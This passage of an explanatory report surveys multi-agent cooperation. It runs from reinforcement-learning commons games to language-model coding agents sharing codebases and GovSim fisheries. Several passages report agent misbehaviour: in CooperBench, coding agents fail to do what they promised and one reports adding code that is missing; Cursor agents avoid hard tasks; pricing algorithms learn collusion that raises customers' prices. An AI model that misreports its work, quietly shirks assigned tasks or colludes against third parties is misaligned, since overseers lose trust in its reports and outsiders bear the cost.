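As in the corridor, identical robots without a rule can only randomise. If the other robot fights with probability *p*, fighting earns an average of 10 − 13*p* points and giving in earns 5 − 5*p*. These are equal when *p* is 5/8, so each robot fights with that probability. Both fight in 39% of contests, and as a result the pair loses an average of 6.25 of the puck's 10 points per contest. Each robot earns about 1.9 on average.

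An ownership rule can prevent these fights. The robot that reaches the puck first defends it, and the other gives in. The pair keeps all 10 points, or 5 each on average if both are equally likely to get there first. Nobody has to enforce the rule, because a newcomer that fights an owner gets −3 instead of 0, and an owner that offers to share gets 5 instead of 10.

The rule prevents the losses from fighting, but there is still only one puck. A robot that always arrives late gets nothing, although it would have earned about 1.9 points per contest without the rule.

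Ownership is also stable only if each robot loses more than half of the puck's value in a fight, so a shortage can destroy a rule that worked well before. Suppose the other pucks run out, and this one becomes worth 20 points. A newcomer now has a reason to fight the owner, because it gets 2 points on average by fighting and none by giving way.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two motives for refusing to cooperate. An agent acts from greed if it can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, and from fear if it would rather fight than let an uncooperative partner exploit it. When the puck is worth 10 points and a fight costs 8, the robots have only greed as a motive to fight. When the puck is worth 20, they have both motives.

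### Learning to attack when food is scarce

Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind tested the effect of scarcity with a simulated game called Gathering. Two agents collected apples on a small grid. Each apple was worth one point and grew back after a fixed time. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a fixed time. A hit earned no points, so the only reason to attack was to get more of the apples.

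Each agent learned from its own rewards, using Q-learning with a small neural network. After 40 million steps of training, agents attacked more often in games where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were very plentiful, even agents that weighted future rewards heavily didn't learn to attack, because one agent couldn't collect all the apples.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why both factors matter. Suppose an agent can eat at most one apple every 5 steps. If a new apple appears every 2 steps, there is enough for both agents, and neither gains by removing the other. If an apple appears only every 10 steps, two agents each get one every 20 steps. Removing the rival for 100 steps gives the attacker 10 apples instead of 5. If aiming takes 20 steps, the attacker misses only one apple in that time. But if the rival returns after 10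 steps, the attacker gains only half an apple, which is less than it missed while aiming.

In this way, scarcity can turn resource competition into goal competition. Both agents want only apples, and more apples would still end the fighting. But once removing the rival is the best way to get apples, each agent has a subgoal that it can achieve only if the other fails to protect itself. A rule that helps agents get past each other doesn't help then, because each is obstructing the other on purpose.

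Leibo and colleagues also matched agents from peaceful games with agents from aggressive ones. In most cases that qualified as social dilemmas, both greed and fear gave agents a reason to attack. Two aggressive agents removed each other in turn, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had.

Agents with larger networks attacked more in Gathering, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, two wolves earned more if both were nearby when one caught the prey. Hunting together was the harder skill there, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. So greater ability doesn't favour either conflict or cooperation in general. But these networks were tiny, with two layers of 32 units by default, so the comparison is weak evidence about much more capable agents.

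### A stock that can run out

In Gathering, apples grew back no matter how many the agents had eaten. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, gave twelve agents a supply of apples that they could destroy. At each step, an empty spot had a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four apples remained nearby, but a 1% chance if one or two remained. If none remained, nothing grew there until the game restarted.

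An agent on its own learned to harvest without using up the supply, but agents in a group have less reason to wait. If leaving an apple on the ground eventually produces six more, a lone agent will get all six, so it should leave the apple. An agent that shares them equally with eleven others can expect only half an apple from waiting, compared with a whole one from eating it now.

The group's behaviour went through three phases. At first the agents moved at random, and apples remained plentiful. After about 900 rounds, they had become so good at harvesting that they destroyed the supply in each round. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. From about round 1,500, they began attacking each other with a beam that removed its target for 25 steps. The harvest then recovered and slightly exceeded its original level.

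The apples lasted longer because some agents were always out of the game, not because the agents had learned restraint. The tunnel-digging robots had also done better when some stayed outside, but they chose to rest, whereas these agents forced each other out. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the round ended.

Attacking was an inefficient way to limit the harvest. Late in training, each agent did better by attacking, however many of the others did the same, but the group would have collected the most if seven of its members had been peaceful. A limit on how much each agent took might have protected the apples without anyone losing time to attacks. (Researchers have since given language-model agents a similar problem, in which they share a fishery.)

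Excluding other agents also protected the apples, but it harmed the agents kept out. When only one agent had a beam, it guarded a territory and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven usually exhausted the rest of the map. When all twelve had beams and walls divided the map into regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up.

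Such games remain a test of whether learning agents can cooperate, and *SocialJax* (2025) is a suite for evaluating agents in them.

### Who pays for punishment

A limit on harvesting would need someone to punish agents that exceed it. Punishing them takes time and may be risky, but everyone benefits if it works, so each agent would prefer to let another do it. This creates a new free-riding problem.

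In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by rewarding the punisher. Eight simulated agents at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. Agents could punish each other with a beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

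Some groups had a rule against eating the poisonous berry. An agent that broke it appeared in a different colour to the others, and an agent that punished it gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In effect, the punishment transferred 35 points from the offender to the punisher, who lost 20 by using the beam, so the group lost 20 points overall each time.

Even unreliable punishment should deter offenders in this game. Eating a forbidden berry earns an agent 4 points, so a 12% chance of losing 35 points makes it a slight loss on average, before counting the poison.

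The agents learned to avoid the poison only when the rule was in place, because the poison took effect too long after they ate the berry for them to learn from the effect alone. With the rule, the group eventually earned more, even after subtracting what it lost to punishment.

Köster and colleagues then added a rule against eating a harmless berry. Avoiding this berry had no direct benefit, yet for a while in the middle of training, groups with both rules earned more than groups with only the rule against the poisonous berry. The extra rule seems to have helped by giving agents more offenders to practice punishing. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever rule it has broken, and agents learned to obey only after others had become good at punishing. Groups with both rules therefore learned to avoid the poison sooner.

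Differences between groups support this explanation. Among 15 populations with only the useful rule, those that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. Among populations with both rules, the correlation was only −0.39 and could have been due to chance.

The experiment shows that learning agents can maintain a rule if they are rewarded for enforcing it, but these agents' goals hardly conflicted. There were enough berries for everyone, and the poison harmed only the agent that ate it. A rule that protects agents from their own mistakes is easier to uphold than one that requires them to give something up for others.

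The simulator also determined who had broken the rule, so the agents couldn't disagree about it. With these payoffs, a punisher avoids a net loss only if at least 57% of the agents it punishes actually broke the rule. Agents that had to judge for themselves could easily be right less often than that.

### Learning the rule from public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learned the rule from each other's behaviour. Each agent could see a record of every time a group member had the chance to punish another, including what that member saw beforehand and whether it punished the other. Each agent used this record to train its own classifier to predict whom the group would punish.

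The designers also gave the agents an internal reward for punishing in line with the classifier's prediction, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anyone else. Punishers lost time that they could have spent collecting food, but the internal reward made up for this loss. Vinitsky and colleagues didn't count the internal rewards when they measured how well a group did.

In one of the two games, agents could replant patches with red, green or blue berries. Berries of each colour grew faster when more patches had that colour. Half the agents got twice as many points from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as many from green. Everyone would benefit from agreeing on a colour, but the two groups had reason to prefer different ones. Each agent would also rather eat than spend time planting.

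We can use a simplified version of this game to estimate how much the camps lose by disagreeing. Suppose a field of one colour produces 100 berries an hour, which the two camps share equally. Each berry is worth 2 points to those who prefer its colour and 1 point to the others. If half the patches are red and half are green, each patch grows berries half as fast, so the field produces only 25 berries of each colour an hour.

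| Field | Points for the red camp | Points for the green camp |
|---|---|---|
| All red | 100 | 50 |
| All green | 50 | 100 |
| Half red, half green, and each camp eats its favourite | 50 | 50 |
| All blue | 50 | 50 |

Even the agents that don't get their preference do no worse than they would in a divided field. In practice they may do better, since agents that disagree also waste time replanting each other's patches.

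With the classifiers, one colour filled more than half the patches on average, and the groups earned more even after subtracting the penalties from punishment. Agents punished those that deviated from their group's choice more than before. The total amount of punishment didn't fall, so the improvement came from a change in whom the agents punished. Colour helped them choose, because an agent took on the colour it had last planted and could turn grey when it ate. Grey agents were usually free riders.

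However, sanctions can preserve a bad rule as effectively as a good one. Some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't plant, the classifiers learn to classify blue as approved, and the agents then punish anyone who tries to change the color.

The agents can also draw the wrong conclusion from the record about what the group disapproves of. An agent may fire at another just to get to a berry first, but this looks the same as a punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the first rule the classifiers learn may be as crude as firing at anyone who might compete for a berry.

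In the second game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than agents without classifiers, but worse than those with the public record. The classifiers also had to stop learning at a fixed point in training, because when they continued, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once nobody breaks a rule, the classifier gets no new examples of offenders and forgets the rule. Another is that agents kept punishing cooperative behaviour by chance, and the classifiers learned to recommend punishing it.

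### Inferring the rule from restraint

An agent can also learn about a rule by noticing what others don't do. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) designed agents that assume everyone follows the same rules while pursuing their own interests. If one of these agents sees another pass up something it would want, it treats this as evidence of a rule against taking it.

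Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance of a rule against picking apples in another agent's territory. It expects agents to leave such apples alone 90% of the time if the rule exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Each time it sees an agent leave one, the odds that the rule exists rise ninefold. Three observations raise its estimate from 5% to 32%, then 81%, then 97%, so it can learn the rule without anyone being punished.

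Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated world with apples, territories and a river. Apples grew more slowly as the river became polluted, so someone had to clean it. Rules could forbid an action, such as taking apples from another's territory, or require one, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once pollution exceeded 30%. Agents could also learn to pay the cleaners, which gave the cleaners a reason to do work that benefited everyone.

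Newcomers learned the rules from experienced agents, and the rules survived as newcomers gradually replaced them. Groups that began without shared rules could also converge on a set. Agents could make this possible by following each potential rule in proportion to how likely they thought it was to be a rule. If every agent waited until it was nearly certain, there might never be anyone following a rule for others to observe.

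Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error. But their agents had the advantage of seeing everything that happened, having a reasonably accurate model of their world, and choosing from a set of possible rules the designers had defined. Vinitsky's agents had to learn from images of their surroundings.

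Knowing a rule also doesn't give an agent a reason to obey it. These agents lost points internally whenever they broke a rule they believed in, and this penalty discouraged free riding. An agent without it could use the same reasoning to predict that others will clean the river, and then spend all its time eating.

The method would also have trouble with a divided group. If an agent from one side leaves an apple alone and an agent from the other takes one, the first observation multiplies the newcomer's odds by nine and the second divides them by nine, so the odds return to their starting value. The newcomer has assumed that everyone follows the same rules, when the two sides follow different ones.

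Agents that agree on a rule may still disagree about how to punish those who break it. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that the rules for punishment vary substantially between human societies. Suppose one of the two robots sharing a puck keeps it too long by mistake. The other fights for a day as punishment and is then ready to share again. If the first robot treats the punishment as a new offence and fights back the next day, each earns 2 points a day instead of 5 until one of them leaves an offence unpunished.

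### When the rule harms outsiders

So far, this report has called a rule good if it benefits the group that follows it, but such a rule may harm everyone else. As an example of collusion, Hammond and colleagues describe sellers whose pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high. Among the sellers, this rule works just like an agreement to share a puck.

Suppose two shops sell the same product to 100 customers a day, and each unit costs the shops 4 euros. If both charge 10 euros, each sells 50 units and makes a profit of 300 euros a day. A shop that cuts its price to 9 attracts all the customers and makes 500. But if the other shop responds with a price war that brings both prices down to 5, each makes 50 a day from then on. The first shop then gains 200 euros once but loses 250 on every later day, so it does better to keep its price at 10.

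An algorithm that sets prices by trial and error can learn this rule without anyone programming it or proposing an agreement. If its rival reliably responds to price cuts, the algorithm can learn that a cut brings one good day followed by many bad ones. Each shop gives up an immediate profit and both end up better off, so this is a social rule in the same sense as yielding at a door.

But together, the customers pay 500 euros a day more than they would in the price war, which is exactly what the shops gain. If some customers can't afford the higher price and go without, customers lose more than the shops gain. The shops see one that cuts its price as a deserter, but the price cut benefits customers.

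The methods that make agents cooperate would make this problem worse. For example, a difference reward based on the shops' combined profit would teach each algorithm to keep its price high even without the threat of a price war, because cutting the price to 9 would reduce that profit from 600 euros to 500. Including the customers' losses in the group's result would remove this incentive. A public record of sanctions would also help keep prices high, because it would help new sellers learn that others will punish them for charging less.

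## Language-model agents that share code, quotas and stocks

Programs can run short of resources they share. Researchers now study this mostly with coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files, run programs and test their own work without a person directing each step. Companies run many of them at once on the same codebase, the set of files that make up a piece of software.

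### What takes the place of floor space

Each agent usually works on its own copy of the codebase, and a program such as Git later merges the copies. If two agents have changed the same lines in different ways, Git can't merge those lines automatically. This is called a merge conflict, and a person or an agent has to resolve it.

Some teams use a merge queue, which tests and merges changes one at a time. If testing takes 10 minutes, at most six changes can merge each hour. Ten agents that each finish one change an hour would lengthen the queue by four changes an hour, even if they never edited the same file.

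Agents may also share computing time and a limit on how often they can call the model. Suppose an account allows 300 requests a minute and each agent makes 20. Fifteen agents use the whole allowance, and a sixteenth only slows the others down. If refused requests count towards the limit, an agent that immediately tries again makes the shortage worse. An agent can instead yield to the others by waiting longer after each refusal.

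The scarcest resource is often a person's attention. Someone who can review 12 changes a day can keep up with three agents that each make four. With a fourth agent, unreviewed changes pile up or the reviewer reads each one less carefully. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin, describes how agents at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, added 266,000 lines while rewriting part of the company's product. The code still needed careful review. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 665 hours to read the added lines.

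All of these shortages are resource competition by the plenty test, because a larger quota or a second reviewer would end them.

### How two agents broke one function

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two agents had to extend the same function in Jinja, a Python library for generating web pages and other text. The function groups items by a shared property, such as users by city. The first agent had to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities; by default, they were to count as the same. The second had to add an option to list the groups in reverse order. The function can easily have both options.

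Both options had to go into the function's signature, the list of inputs at its top. Git treats neighbouring changes as a single block, so if each agent had just added its own option, the two copies would have conflicted. The agents anticipated this and exchanged ten messages, totalling more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines each would edit and in what order.

To avoid the conflict, the second agent put both options into its own copy. But it reported the wrong default for the first agent's option, so "CA" and "ca" would count as different cities unless the user chose otherwise. Neither agent noticed, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues point out that one message stating the correct default would have prevented the failure.

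The agents competed for a resource when they needed the same few lines, and they handled this reasonably well. The default was a different problem. The two designs were incompatible because an option can't be both on and off by default, however many lines there are, and one agent's work undid the other's. By Matarić's definition, this is goal competition between subgoals. But the second agent gained nothing from the wrong default and would presumably have changed it if asked. Like the two box-pushing robots, the agents got in each other's way because they lacked information.

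Incompatible designs can cause failures even if the agents never edit the same lines. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a program that looks up prices in a database. One agent makes the program faster by having it keep a copy of each price it looks up, and changes the update function so that it deletes the copy when the price changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once. This function doesn't delete the copies, because there were none in the version that the second agent was working on. Git merges the two changes without a conflict. If someone uses the new function to cut a price from 100 to 80, the program still returns 100.

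Giving each agent its own files therefore doesn't prevent such failures, or even all merge conflicts. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 715 pairs of proposed changes. In 47.3% of the pairs that conflicted, the two changes had no edited files in common. This can happen when one copy of the codebase contains earlier changes that the other lacks.

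### One agent against two

The Jinja case is one of 652 tasks in *CooperBench*, which cover 12 software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code, and Khatua and colleagues tested whether the merged code passed the tests for both features. For comparison, they gave both features to a single agent. With GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, a single agent completed 315 tasks and a pair completed 183. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from the same year, a single agent completed 307 and a pair completed 168.

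The single agent had an advantage because it knew both features from the start, whereas each agent in a pair saw only its own. The comparison also measures only success, not speed. Two agents may finish sooner, so a user who can easily check the result and try again might still prefer them.

In a small experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent failed independently of the others, the two-agent result would imply success rates of 57% for three agents and 47% for four. If instead each pair of agents had an independent chance of clashing, the rates would be 32% and 10%, because three agents form three pairs and four form six. The actual rates are between these estimates, which suggests that clashes between agents account for some of the decline, though 46 tasks are too few to say how much.

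Messages helped the agents avoid merge conflicts but not complete more tasks. Pairs using GPT-5 succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without messages, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents could agree on where to edit but not on what to build. The researchers may have contributed to this by instructing the agents to prevent merge conflicts and to specify exact file paths and line numbers, which gave the agents less reason to discuss a default value.

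Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% to agents that had information about what their partner was doing but didn't act on it. They attributed another 32% to agents that didn't do what they had promised. For example, an agent might report adding code that was missing from the merged version. Its partner, working on a separate copy, couldn't check.

More recent models have the same difficulty. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models from 2026 on 155 pairs of tasks. In "complementary" pairs, the agents' code has to work together, as when one agent writes a function that the other's code uses. In "contradictory" pairs, the obvious solutions conflict, but a more careful design could satisfy both requests. The table gives the success rates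 for Claude Opus 4.8.

| | Complementary pairs | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |

The requests in these tasks were compatible, since one agent that could run the tests while working solved 98% of them. Only the agents' chosen designs conflicted, so "contradictory" is too strong a word for the tasks. Telling each agent that the other existed didn't help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right subjects, but they read messages too late or didn't do what they had agreed.

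Agents that took turns editing the same copy of the code succeeded in about half of cases, whether each was allowed one turn or more. A single agent given both tasks still did better. With 100 agents taking turns, the last would have to wait for the other 99.

Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that agents can't solve separately, so their results don't show how often agents clash in ordinary work. Xia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on tasks designed to cause a clash, and its code failed after a merge with another change in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received an accurate description of the other change, 89 runs succeeded. They found only one clash in 834 runs based on pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used web framework, but developers had already reviewed those changes and probably made them compatible in the process. How often agents clash before anyone reviews their work remains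 unknown.

### Locks, claims and roles

Developers who run many agents on one codebase have tried some of the same rules as roboticists. At Cursor, Lin and his coworkers first let agents coordinate through a shared file where each could see what the others were doing and claim a task. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. But agents held the lock for too long or didn't release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

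A lock can limit a group's output even if every agent releases it on time. Suppose a task takes an agent 10 minutes, and the agent holds the lock for 4 of them. Because only one agent can hold the lock at a time, the group can finish at most one task every 4 minutes. An agent working alone finishes one every 10 minutes, so a group of any size can produce at most 2.5 times as much as a single agent.

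Cursor then let agents read the file freely but rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This worked better than the lock, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes instead. That may have been a rational way to avoid conflict, but the hard parts of the project didn't get done.

Assigning roles to the agents solved most of this. Planners created tasks, and workers carried them out without coordinating. After each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Lin reports that hundreds of workers could then add code to the same project with few conflicts, and that one such group wrote more than a million lines of a web browser in about a week. Cursor also tried a separate role for checking quality and resolving conflicts, but dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it removed. Lin's group found GPT-5.2, a model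 from late 2025, best suited to such long projects.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes a simpler system at Anthropic. In early 2026, 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name, and Git rejected the file if another agent had already claimed the task. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

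This worked while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, since each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, which was in effect a single task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so they were no more useful than one agent. Matarić's robots had the same problem when they all headed home at "night".

Carlini solved this by creating more places to work instead of adding a rule about who could work where. He used an established compiler for most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the agents' own compiler for the rest, so each agent met different bugs in different files. He also gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code.

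Both accounts come from companies that sell coding agents, and neither includes a controlled comparison. Carlini didn't compare his agents with a single agent run at the same cost, and Lin gives the output of "two or three" agents without explaining how he measured it. The accounts are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how much each rule helped.

Two recent papers propose more systematic versions of these rules. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) presents a way for agents to claim and divide tasks through records stored in Git, without a central server. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats the problem as scheduling. A planner gives each agent a separate part of the code and fixes the order of merging before the agents start, much as territories and a right-of-way rule do for robots. The planner can only account for known connections between tasks, so it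 might miss a clash like the one over stored prices.

### When extra agents help

Teams are better suited to work that divides naturally than to working on a shared function. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent.

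Teams did best at financial analysis, where one agent could study the news about a company while another read its official filings and a third looked at its operations. A team with a coordinator scored 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent. On a planning task based on Minecraft, every kind of team did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent. To make a wall, one team assigned an agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to build it. A single agent needed only three steps, and the extra agents used up the budget on messages.

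In software engineering, all four kinds of team did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent. Each of these tests used only 20 problems, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Communication grew faster than team size. A single agent took about 7 turns per task on average, a team with a coordinator took 28, and a team whose members also talked to each other took 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to these results in which the number of turns rises roughly with the 1.7th power of team size. Doubling a team from four agents to eight would roughly triple the number of turns, although the data did not include teams that large. Agents that share a fixed budget compete for computing time even when they do unrelated work, because as the number of turns grows, each turn has to be shorter or the team uses up the budget.

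Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less left to gain. Their own data include exceptions to this rule of thumb. A single agent scored 63% on office tasks, yet one kind of team did about 6% better. On command-line tasks, where a single agent scored only 34%, teams did from 2% better to 19% worse. The effect behind the threshold was also no longer statistically significant when they accounted for having only six sets of tasks. Whether a task can be divided seems to predict whether a team will help better than the task's difficulty does.

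### A shared stock of fish

Agents that share a codebase usually aim to make it work, but agents that share a stock of fish each gain by taking more, as the apple-harvesting agents did. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each group consists of five copies of the same model, which privately decide each month how much to take. If the stock falls below 5 units, it collapses and no agent can take any more.

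Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If one of them takes 15 instead, the stock falls to 90 tonnes at the start of the second month, 70 at the start of the third and 30 at the start of the fourth. The agents are now trying to take 55 tonnes a month, so they empty the lake in the fourth month.

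The best survival rate in GovSim, meaning the share of simulations in which the stock lasted, was below 54%. The agents used models from 2024 or earlier, and all but the most capable failed to sustain the stock. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. Agents that decide privately don't know each other's plans, so they can't foresee a shortage those plans would cause. If they talk, they can agree on a limit, even if nothing enforces it.

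A stock may collapse because the agents were selfish or because they didn't work out how quickly it would shrink. One version of the simulation tests the second explanation by adding a warning to the prompt (the text that a model receives before it decides) that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The warning supplies both the calculation and a reason for restraint, so either could cause an improvement. Having one agent make all five harvests would help to separate the two, because an agent that still emptied the lake would have made a mistake rather than cheated.

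More recent work gives the agents institutions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in a GovSim commons and cites other 2026 work on elected leaders and reputation. The survival rates from 2024 are poor predictors of how current models would behave, with or without such institutions.

### Names that become conventions

Language-model agents can also settle on a rule without discussing it. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had agents play a naming game in pairs. Each agent picked a name from a list, and both scored higher if they picked the same one. Each agent's prompt listed both players' choices and points from its earlier rounds. Groups using Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, settled on a shared name, much as robots in a corridor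 might settle on keeping right.

The choice of name often wasn't random. All 40 groups chose M over Q, X over Y, and Alice over Bob. With F and J, 24 of the 40 chose F, which could easily be chance. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they favoured A from the start, and the groups settled on it.

Copies of one model start with the same preferences, so they may agree quickly whether or not the option they choose is the best one. This is harmless if any name will do, but it could matter if agents built on different models lean towards different conventions and then have to work together.

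### Rules that are written, agreed or learned

When agents take turns or stay out of each other's files, a developer may have written the rule into the prompt or the software, the agents may have worked it out among themselves during the task, or training may have changed the model so that it follows the rule without being told.

Developers rely mostly on written rules, such as Cursor's roles, Carlini's task claims and the sentence about overfishing in GovSim. Software can also enforce such a rule, as Git does when it rejects a second claim to the same task, but a sentence in the prompt works only if the model follows it.

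The agents in *CooperBench* sometimes agreed on their own rules. In some successful attempts, they divided the file by line number or chose between two complete plans before starting. The naming conventions also came from the agents, although the agents never discussed them. These conventions arose from the record of earlier rounds in each agent's prompt, without any change to the models, so deleting the record would return the agents to their initial preferences.

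There is much less evidence that language models learn social rules through training in groups, as Matarić's robots did. *CoRe-Code* (2026) comes closest. It uses reinforcement learning to train a planner, an agent that writes a plan for other agents to turn into code. With three small models from the Qwen2.5 (2024) and Qwen3 (2025) families, a measure of how much the planner helped the others rose steadily during training. *DecompRL* (2026) trains one copy of a model to divide a problem into up to six functions and another copy to write them. It trains only one copy at a time, so neither has to adapt to a partner that is still changing. It assigns credit by comparing results with and without a given contribution, a method closely related to the difference reward.

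Both methods teach agents to divide work or make a partner's work easier. They don't teach an agent to wait for another, announce a change that might break someone else's code, or leave fish for next month. In both methods, the agents work on one task for a shared result, so they have no conflict of interest.

Even an agent that yields without instructions may not have learned to do so from working with others. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people taking turns, claiming tasks and apologising for overwriting each other's work. To show that group training taught the rule, an experimenter would have to remove the rule from the prompt and the software, clear the record of earlier conversations, and pair the agent with unfamiliar partners. If the agent still yielded more often than the same model did before training, and the group lost less time as a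 result, the result would be comparable to Matarić's with four robots.
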